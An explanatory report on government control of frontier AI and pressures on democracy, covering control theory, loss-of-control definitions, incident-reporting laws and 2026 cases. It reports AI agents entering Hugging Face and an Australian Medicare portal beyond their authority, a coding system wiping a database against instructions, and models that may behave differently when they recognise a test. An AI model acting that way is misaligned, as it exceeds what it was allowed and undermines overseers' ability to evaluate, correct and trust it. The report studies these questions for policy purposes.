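# Can governments keep control of advanced AI, and does AI put democratic institutions under pressure?

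## The two claims and who makes them

Two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) and government have become common since 2023, and people often make them together. The first is that governments may lose the ability to steer or stop the most advanced AI systems. The second is that AI weakens the conditions on which democratic institutions depend. These institutions include elections, legislatures, courts, accountable agencies and a free press, along with the rules that bind them. The claims share some evidence and some advocates, but they rest on different premises, and a reasonable person could accept either one and reject the other.

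### The systems, the companies and the states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each model consists of a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies attempt it. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Nvidia designs many of the chips the industry uses. In September 2026 the heads of all six companies signed an accord on AI with President Donald Trump. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors.

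Two years earlier, most people knew AI as a tool for looking up information and making pictures. Frontier models now also run as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code terminal, with little human direction. Researchers often rate them by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled person. The shift to agents matters for government because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but someone has to notice an agent's action before anyone can undo it.

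According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed in July 2026 that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own agents were responsible. Writers on AI safety use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system operates outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Loss of control comes in degrees, and IST's scale of warning levels runs from normal operation to a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. The Hugging Face intrusion falls well short of the top of that scale because the company contained it.

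The United States and China matter more than other states. The United States has legal authority over the companies just named, so its decisions affect more of frontier AI development than those of any other government. China has its own developers, some of which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. The United States restricts the export of advanced chips to China, and Democrats in Congress have opened an investigation into how the Commerce Department came to approve some of the sales, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Most other governments can set terms for the AI products that reach their markets, but they have little direct authority over the developers.

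### The argument that governments are losing control

The control argument has three premises.

1. A government controls AI only if it can see what developers and their systems are doing, decide what to do about it, and act on the decision, with enough speed and force to change the outcome.
2. Advanced AI makes it harder to see, to decide and to act.
3. Governments are not making up the difference.

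If all three are true, governments are losing control of advanced AI, or will lose it as the systems improve.

The first premise is almost a definition. If control means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, a government must repeatedly sense, decide and intervene. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and it doesn't work if any part is broken. An agency has no control if it has excellent inspectors but no power to order anything, or if it has sweeping powers but learns of a danger a year late. This gives pessimists an advantage in argument, because they need to show only one failure, while optimists have to defend the whole cycle.

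Several things make the cycle harder to run. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful, because people find it harder to understand why the models do what they do. This is an advocate's judgment rather than a measurement. Deciding is harder because the technology changes while legislators are still drafting laws. Acting is harder because some steps, most clearly publishing open weights, are irreversible, and because a government may depend on the developer to switch a system off. Some members of Congress want to require certain companies to preserve a "kill switch" for their systems, which would have little point if everyone could take that ability for granted.

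The third premise is important because the first two could also be true of many technologies that governments ended up governing. Aircraft became faster and more complicated, and governments responded with licences, inspectors and accident investigators. A pessimist about AI has to show that state capacity (the staff, money, expertise and legal authority with which a government carries out its decisions) is growing more slowly than the difficulty of governing AI.

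The evidence on that point is suggestive so far. In April and June 2025, IST ran role-playing exercises about an urgent loss of control at a frontier AI company and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. The results of such exercises depend a good deal on the scenario their designers choose. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how budget and staffing cuts have weakened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps defend American networks. It also expects questions about how leadership changes have affected the government's centre for evaluating AI models. These are predictions about hearings, but the cuts themselves suggest that the government is not catching up.

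The control argument is about governments, which is easy to forget when the news is about runaway agents. A government could keep all its powers to investigate, fine or close a company that lost control of an agent for an afternoon. It could also be powerless over an AI system that obeyed its owner perfectly, if the owner were too valuable or too far away to coerce. For this argument, the main questions about incidents like the one in July are what officials knew, how soon they knew it and what they could do.

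### The argument that AI weakens democracy

The democracy argument can take the same form.

1. Democratic institutions rest on three conditions: rulers need the cooperation of many people, voters are able to judge what their rulers do, and public procedures fit the amount of work that human beings can produce.
2. AI weakens these conditions.
3. Institutions adapt too slowly to replace what they lose.

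It follows that democratic institutions come under growing pressure, and that some may keep their outward form after they have stopped constraining anyone.

The first condition leads to the dependence argument, which holds that rulers respect citizens partly because they need their work, taxes and obedience, and that AI could remove this need. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on an internet forum, sets out the argument. Industrialisation gathered workers in cities, where they could organise and strike, and states came to depend on broad taxation and mass armies. These changes made it harder for rulers to ignore ordinary people, and machines that produce, watch and fight with few human hands would make it easier. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that no accepted theory explains which of these developments caused democracy. If dependence on workers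 merely accompanied the rise of democracy, losing that dependence need not bring democracy down.

Voters' ability to judge is the condition that gets the most public attention. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, George and Klaus (2026) report on their summer 2025 survey of Californians about AI and elections. Only 8% were very confident that they could tell real content from fake online, and 57% were very concerned about the influence of deepfakes (convincing fabricated audio or video) and other AI-generated content. These figures measure worry, not how often fakes deceive people or change a vote. But a public that distrusts everything it sees may be a problem even if the fakes persuade nobody.

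The third condition is less familiar. A legislator's office can read its mail, and an agency can consider every comment on a proposed rule, partly because letters take people time to write, which acts as an unintended safeguard. In the Journal of Democracy's collection *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, Kreps and Kriner warn that generative AI can flood both personal correspondence and the media, confusing officials as well as voters.

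People who make the democracy argument often cite the worldwide decline of democracy, which is real. George and Klaus report that the level of democracy experienced by the average person in 2024 had fallen back to that of 1985, and that autocracies now outnumber democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in twenty years. They also find that countries growing more autocratic have outnumbered those growing more democratic since 2009. This imbalance began more than a decade before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. The figures do indirectly support the premise about slow adaptation, since institutions that were already losing ground have less capacity to handle a new strain.

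### Why the claims are independent

Suppose a government licenses every large data centre, audits every frontier model and can shut down any system within the hour, but uses the same systems to track its critics and replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order. The claim that AI puts democratic institutions under pressure would be true in that country, even though the claim that governments cannot control AI would be false. The example is not limited to dictatorships, since Feldstein, another contributor to the Journal of Democracy's collection, warns that AI is a temptation for democratic governments too.

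The reverse can also happen. In a country with honest elections and a free press, voters might demand strict limits on AI, which parliament passes and the courts uphold. The limits would achieve little if the developers were abroad and the model weights were already on thousands of computers. Citizens could still direct and remove their government, but it would have no effective way to affect AI.

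The two claims are connected in practice. Democratic control of AI means that citizens can direct and remove the people who make decisions about it, through elections, courts and representatives. This requires a government that answers to citizens and can make developers comply. Remedies for one problem can also worsen the other. Emergency powers over data centres, secret access to models and a strong central regulator would all help governments control AI, but each would also give more power to whoever holds office. Anyone worried about both problems therefore has to ask who would oversee the people applying each remedy.

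### Proponents and doubters

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made the control argument to students of democracy early on. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) described "rogue AIs", dangerous systems that would carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended them, and proposed an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, holds that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. It has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so it was already convinced when it interpreted the 2026 incidents as confirmation. Some heads of AI companies express similar concern. AP reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one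 in four.

Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, the political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl had set out the main fears about AI and democracy. In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (2024), they argued that deception at an unprecedented scale could undermine the foundations of democracy, and that the cost of building models and the race to build them could concentrate public or private power beyond democratic accountability. Jackson and Woolley, writing after the 2024 elections in *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy* (2025), argued that attention should move to slower harms, including a concentration of wealth and power that leaves only the facade of democracy. George and Klaus are harder to place because they see substantial threats but also expect AI to improve representation and public services. They complain that the projects meant to bring about these improvements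 are small and fragmented.

The best-known doubters are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades and judges preparation for catastrophic risks to be on track, though unfinished. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), he and Kapoor respond to an opponent who accepts that the economic effects look ordinary so far but thinks AI can become dangerous in new fields quickly enough to justify restricting what companies release. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can absorb harm, but concede that governments have been reluctant to fund it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, publicly disagreed with the warnings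 Bengio signed in 2023. Farrell and Shalizi cast doubt on the democracy argument in an essay published by the Knight Institute. They deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a truly post-human bureaucracy, and if they are right, rulers will still need many people.

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay came out in May 2026, two months before the intrusion at Hugging Face, and both camps can cite the intrusion as support. Agents exceeded their authority, as the pessimists had predicted. Hugging Face then found and contained them with its own defences, which is roughly how resilience is supposed to work, and 80,000 Hours itself accepts that the incidents so far have done no significant damage. The two camps disagree about whether defenders will still manage this against much more capable systems, and a contained intrusion is weak evidence for either side.

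### The political setting in December 2026

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, as AP reported in *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, and take control in January 2027. They are preparing many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump, who favours "self-policing" by the industry, has threatened vetoes. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats will have 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, well short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override him. A binding federal law therefore needs either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, and some Republicans have already joined proposals to slow AI down. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI has developed too fast. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor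 in their vote, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports, though that question doesn't separate fear of AI from anger about electricity bills.

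## What it means for a government to be in control

If the president vetoes every AI bill that Congress passes in 2027, some people will say the American government has lost control of AI, and others will say it has decided not to use the control it has. They may agree on all the facts and disagree only about what "control" means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely explain what control is. They themselves define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that a person or institution wants.

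The definition excludes anything that would have happened anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. It also excludes luck, so lottery winners don't control whether they win. If AI companies would have hired outside auditors without September's accord with the president, the audits aren't evidence of government control. A year without a disaster isn't evidence of it either, if that was luck.

Chin and colleagues also put the definition into notation. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning whatever people, machines and procedures someone uses to pursue it. Then *f(g, s)* is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it, and "no" otherwise. A government is in control of *g* if it has some *s* available for which *f(g, s)* is "yes". Because the definition applies to each goal separately, a government can be in control of one goal and not of another.

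A weakness of the definition is that a government could stay in control by setting easier goals, since what counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A government that gave up on preventing dangerous AI and aimed only to publish guidance about it would still count as in control. A useful assessment of a government's control therefore has to hold the goal fixed, for example "halt a dangerous system within a day".

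### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues argue that control has four requirements, which they draw partly from cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves.

Being in control first requires the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail. A deadlocked parliament can't adopt a goal in law, at least on the subject that divides it. Changing goals is just as important. A driver who finds the road to the airport blocked will lose the holiday by insisting on the original route, but can save it by taking another route or booking a later flight.

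Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Each part can fail while appearing to work. A bus company that cuts routes using data from its timetable app may have accurate data about app users and still misjudge how many elderly people take the bus. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, engineers had identified the risk that certain seals would fail in the cold, but managers under pressure to keep to the schedule launched anyway. France built sophisticated fortifications along the Maginot Line, and Germany went around them through Belgium. A law that covers only the developers a government can easily reach could fail in the same way.

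The third requirement is requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. It means having enough capacity, and enough different responses, to deal with whatever disturbances arise. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may be too weak for a blizzard. Speed and frequency matter as well as strength, since even a powerful system is no better if its thermostat takes a reading only once a year. Similarly, a democracy may be unable to correct a serious mistake in time if its elections are too far apart and it has no way to remove a leader between them.

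Finally, the goals of the parts must be close enough to the goals of the whole. A delivery company can't steer every truck, so it uses rules and bonuses to make its drivers want to deliver the right parcels on time. The drivers can have other goals too, as long as these don't interfere with their work. In government, a trade ministry that courts AI developers and a safety agency that restricts them may undermine each other even if both do their jobs well.

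Alignment and variety can conflict. Strict rules keep drivers in line with the company's wishes, but they also remove the discretion a driver needs when a road is closed. No government can have as much as it would like of everything on the list, but it can be in control without that, just as a shepherd with a good dog can control a flock without controlling each sheep.

### The AI system, the developer and society

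Government control of AI can mean control of the AI system itself, the company that develops it, or its effects on society, and each requires different tools. To control a system, someone has to be able to direct, correct or stop it. Controlling a developer takes legal authority that the company can't ignore or escape. The effects on society also depend on many others, including users, employers, schools and criminals.

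A government can control an AI developer without controlling the developer's system. Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw an AI agent, and the company wants to obey but can't find all the copies. The opposite happens when a ministry downloads an open-weights model from abroad and runs it on its own computers. The ministry can switch off its copy whenever it likes, but it has no say over the foreign company that trained the model or what that company builds next.

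Controlling both AI models and their developers doesn't guarantee control of the effects. A model may do exactly what its users ask, and its developer may obey every law, while the users generate more false evidence than the courts can check. Chin and colleagues emphasise that disruption alone can cause people to lose control in this way, without any AI system gaining it.

A government may also control some effects of AI without controlling the systems or their developers. A small country can't dictate terms to OpenAI, but it can keep paper ballots and make its banks confirm large transfers in person. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend relies on this kind of control. It works for harms that society can absorb or block at the point of impact. If a harm is too large or too fast for that, a government would need control over the systems or their developers.

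### Degrees of loss

Most writing on loss of control is about AI systems, and definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions that came out of long consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition, as Chin and colleagues paraphrase it, also concerns AI systems that operate outside human control.

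The choice between the two wordings affects which incidents count as loss of control. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Under a literal reading of the European code, this could be loss of control, because nobody was reliably directing the system. It doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people easily regained control.

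To make the term more precise, Stix and colleagues rank events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They end up with three categories:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

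In their view, a deviation is not serious enough to count as loss of control. The wiped database is one example, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face looks like another. The International AI Safety Report's wording mostly fits the bounded category, in which people may eventually regain control but have no clear way to do so. Read literally, the wording also covers extinction, since nobody would be left to regain control.

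The evidence for where to draw the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control is weak. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They set the boundary at about $1.4 billion, the threshold that a 2011 American government risk assessment used for a national-level cyberattack on data, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none fell below the threshold. But the cheapest would cost about $30 billion, some twenty times the threshold, so the scenarios don't show where the boundary should be. The same risk assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for earthquakes and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. People who write about AI catastrophes also have little reason to write about small mishaps, so the lack of cheap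 scenarios is weak evidence that small failures are different in kind.

A bigger problem is that Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Their chart therefore has no place for an event that is persistent but not yet severe, such as an AI system that copies itself across thousands of computers and does no damage for a month. A government should worry about such an event more than the event's cost so far would suggest. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is imperfect, that their boundaries are inexact, and that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

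None of these categories measures government control directly. Officials might learn of a trivial deviation from the newspapers and have no power to do anything about it. They might also detect a bounded event early, order the right shutdowns and contain it at great expense. In that case, the government was in control of the containment even though nobody was in control of the AI system.

### Unable, unwilling or never in control

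The definition is harder to apply to a government that could regulate AI but chooses not to. Chin and colleagues seem to give two answers. They hold that control depends on what a system will do, not what it can do. If the owner of a powerful heater has set it never to run at full strength, the house will still get cold in a blizzard. By that reasoning, a government that never uses its powers isn't in control. According to their notation, however, a government is in control of a goal if an adequate system is available to it, whether or not it uses that system.

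Availability seems the better test here, because inability and unwillingness have different remedies. A government is unable to achieve a goal if it would fail despite trying. It is unwilling if it could succeed but doesn't try, perhaps because it never adopted the goal. More inspectors or stronger legal powers can fix inability but not unwillingness, which requires a change of mind or a change of government. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the government would achieve the goal if the people in charge gave the order tomorrow.

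This depends on who counts as being in charge. President Trump is unwilling, since he could sign a binding AI law but prefers not to. A majority in Congress that wants such a law but can't override his veto is unable to enact one. The federal government as a whole is like the deadlocked parliament, which can't set a goal because its parts disagree. The resulting lack of a law doesn't prove that AI moves too fast or is too complicated to govern.

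Still, a government that is unwilling to control AI can become unable to. This happens immediately when it lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, and more slowly when an agency lets go engineers who would take years to replace. Pressure can also make a government's refusal to act less free than it looks. If ministers leave developers alone because they expect the companies to move abroad otherwise, they have still made a choice, but they had few options.

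Another hard case is a government that owns an AI system it doesn't understand. Ownership gives it legal authority and usually an off switch, but not the ability to predict what the system will do. Chin and colleagues cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must have a good model of whatever it regulates. How good that model must be depends on the goal. Officials need to know very little about an AI system to shut it down, but a great deal to be confident that it treats everyone fairly.

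Between 2013 and 2019, authorities in the Netherlands used AI to flag supposedly high-risk welfare applicants. The system discriminated against certain groups, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Officials were in control in the sense that they could presumably have turned the system off at any time, but they didn't control whether it flagged the right people.

Control can also lapse without anybody deciding to give it up. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), based on research that included 14 expert interviews, found that oversight tends to degrade as AI agents prove useful. Operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. This is expert judgment rather than a measured rate, but it is plausible in any busy office. Such a lapse falls somewhere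 between inability and unwillingness to keep control. An official could have checked the agent's work on any given day, but after a few years nobody may remember how to do the work without it.

Some critics object that nobody can lose control of technology because nobody ever had it. Chin and colleagues discuss a more radical version of this objection by Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the dispute is largely about framing. If observing a system and changing its conditions reliably produces the desired result, that is control in the sense that matters, however indirect. Without the word "control", it would be hard to describe the difference between a government that can steer its economy somewhat and one that can't steer it at all.

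The objection is right about some goals, though. Most governments never had authority over frontier AI developers, so it is more accurate to say they lack control than that they are losing it. The same governments may have had fairly good control over bank fraud or the reliability of evidence in court, and AI could take that away. The United States does have authority over developers, though advances in AI could make that authority less effective in practice. A government can also gain control. Putting a person on the moon was an absurd goal for most of history, but by the middle of the twentieth century it was plausible for the United States.

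### Too weak or too strong

A government could meet all four requirements and still be a tyranny, since none of them gives citizens democratic control over it. Chin and colleagues describe voting as a way to align the government with the people, because politicians are less likely to do things they expect to lose office for. Rulers can instead align the people with the government by restricting what citizens may say, and AI may make that easier.

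The best-known model of this tension comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and neither dominates the other. Outside the corridor, a country has either an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect anyone's rights, or a "despotic Leviathan", a state strong enough to suppress society. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) A country stays in the corridor when the state and society grow stronger together, with citizens demanding an effective government and pushing back when it overreaches.

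*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the model to artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. It gives several reasons why the corridor is narrow. The state and private groups both keep trying to expand their power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen either one. Industrialisation was one such shock, and democratic states adapted to it with social security and formal collective bargaining. The right balance also differs between countries, so a country can't simply import another's institutions.

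AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Bullock and colleagues expect that governments could use it to analyse huge amounts of data in real time and watch individuals far more closely than they can now. But if similar systems spread widely, individuals and private organisations could use them to weaken or overwhelm the state. In ARI's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, a short version for general readers, Bullock compares democracies to high-wire walkers and big leaps in technology to gusts of wind.

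For AI policy, the model implies that a state can be too weak to stop a developer, or strong enough to use the developer's AI against its own citizens. A stronger regulator therefore needs stronger courts, legislators and journalists to check it. But the argument rests on theory and historical analogy. Bullock and colleagues don't show how to measure a country's position in the corridor, so it is hard to know in advance whether a particular law gives the state too much power or too little.

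The main objection is that the model has only two players, the state and society, while AI involves at least one more, the developers. The corridor allows the state and society to become stronger together, but it isn't clear where developers fit. They are private organisations, so they belong with society, yet a company that becomes too powerful for ministers to restrain doesn't make citizens freer by doing so. Chin and colleagues don't discuss the corridor, but they point out that several parties can lose control at the same time. They cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. A failure at one of these companies could disrupt many businesses at once, leaving governments, customers and perhaps the developer itself with less control.

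Bullock and colleagues could reply that a state too weak to restrain such a company is an absent Leviathan. That term describes the state's position well enough, but it leaves out the citizens'. If power is moving from both the state and its citizens to a few companies, a law that strengthens the government against those companies might also increase democratic control, as long as voters and courts can still restrain the government.

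## What governments can know about AI systems and their developers

A government has to find out what an AI system is doing before it can make decisions about it. Developers have most of what officials would need for this sensing part of the control loop, including the models, the records of what the models have done, and the staff who can interpret them. Officials mostly see what developers publish or choose to send them.

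Many industries know more than their regulators, but this gap is harder to manage with frontier AI than with drugs. A drug company understands its pills better than the health ministry does, yet the ministry copes because it can demand the trial data and because scientists broadly agree on how to test whether a pill works.

### Why developers know more

Developers run models internally before releasing them, and a law that applies only once a model is released does not cover this period. This gap mattered less when unreleased models were chatbots that only employees could use, but an unreleased agent with internet access can affect people outside the company.

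Developers also design most of the tests. They choose which dangers to test for, how thoroughly to test for them and how much of the results to publish. An official who doubts the results can't easily check them with a standard method, because there is no agreed method for several of the most serious dangers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposal for federal oversight, lists loss of control and help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among these dangers. Under the proposal, the American government's testing centre would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models would be tested.

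A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Regulators approved the cars for years, and the fraud came out after outside researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, since tests often look artificial and its training data includes a great deal about them. Developers have already reported models commenting, during a test, that they seem to be in one. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though bad behaviour is still informative.

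This makes records of what models do outside tests, or in tests that accidentally affect the real world, much more valuable. In 2026, Australia learned that such records can go unread for a long time.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

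OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team was reviewing what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face. For those 54 days, OpenAI had the record but apparently didn't know what was in it, so the usual complaint that companies know things governments don't doesn't quite fit. A duty to report incidents would have made no difference, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report. It's hard to say when OpenAI would have looked if Hugging Face hadn't caught its agents in July.

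OpenAI is easier to blame for the next delay, which lasted 29 days. It knew about the access by 12 August but told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access, or 84 if the access is dated in American time and the notification in Australian time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explains that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, and says it has learned to notify people even with partial information. A legal deadline could plausibly have shortened this delay.

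The government was responsible for the rest of the delay. OpenAI sent its message at 2:42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read it for almost 36 hours. A weekend followed, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent got in.

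The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon someone in the minister's office asked the agency's head of cybersecurity whether he had brought in the institute. He said no, because the first effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem as a cyber incident. His answer is partly reasonable, since the portal did have a weakness that needed fixing. But Australia had opened the institute earlier that year to deal with this kind of event, and nobody had made sure it would be told when one happened. A government can easily fix that by setting up a contact number and a rule about who calls whom.

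Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. If so, Australia learned of it only because the company reviewed its own records and chose to report what it found.

Citizens learned of the breach later still, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). In the days before, officials had worried that OpenAI would go public first, and the agency's cybersecurity chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. There can be good reasons to keep a weakness quiet until someone has fixed it, but a government that learns more about AI doesn't necessarily give voters more control over it. In this case, much of what the public knows came out because a senator asked for the documents.

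### How much more is there?

The number of Australian government sites known to be affected rose as OpenAI investigated, from at least four in a late September Reuters report to at least five by the October hearing. OpenAI's agents also reached US government websites. By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of cybersecurity incidents involving unintended actions by agents. Its review goes back only to November 2025, so it doesn't cover what earlier agents may have done.

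Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no such cases in Australia. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, the company had gone through "hundreds of millions of transcripts". Anthropic may well be right, but the committee had no independent way to check. A month before OpenAI's email, Australia would have had no reason to doubt a similar assurance from OpenAI.

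More encouragingly, Kwon also testified that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but the drop from 83 days to two suggests that much of the original delay came from OpenAI's priorities and that the technology did not make it unavoidable.

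### What states have built

Several governments now employ people to test AI models directly. Britain set up the best known of these testing bodies in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It writes its own tests, which partly addresses the problem of developers designing the tests for their own models. It often runs these tests before a model is released, under agreements with the developers that give it early access.

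The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is a standards and testing body with no general power to make a developer hand over a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for federal agencies to review new frontier models, but Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary.

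Members of Congress have proposed several ways to change this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section on the centre. A Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would go further and put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a set threshold of computing power would have to submit models to the programme before selling them. This would solve the problem of access, but officials would still need tests that measure the right thing.

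### Who must report what

Most legislative effort has gone into requiring developers to report information, which is cheaper than having the state collect it. The main rules and proposals on incident reporting differ in important ways.

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
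| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a public authority if life is at imminent risk |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Proposed | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if life is at imminent risk |
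| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | The Secretary of Commerce | Seven days |

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups with the California and New York laws. Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the last bill in the table, the AI Incident Reporting Act. The argument for it in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* is that the federal government has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model.

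The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadlines, which get most of the attention. California's law was already in force in June 2026, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. Under that law, loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare access caused neither, so on a plain reading that part of the law didn't apply.

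The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, drops the condition about injury, so loss of control would be a "critical safety incident" even if it hurt no one. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so the disagreement about wording in the last section has practical consequences here. A developer could argue in good faith that an agent that got into a statistics portal and did little harm was a minor deviation. Services Australia itself called the impact low. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count.

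If the FRONTIER Act had been law and the Medicare access had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it, starting when it had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had happened. If it reached that point on 12 August, the report would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it told anyone in Australia. The report would have gone to an official in Washington, and the summary from Trahan's office mentions no duty to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered. The Act would not have shortened the first 54 days. A rule like this also gives a company a small reason not to search its records too hard, because the 72 hours don't start until it has enough facts.

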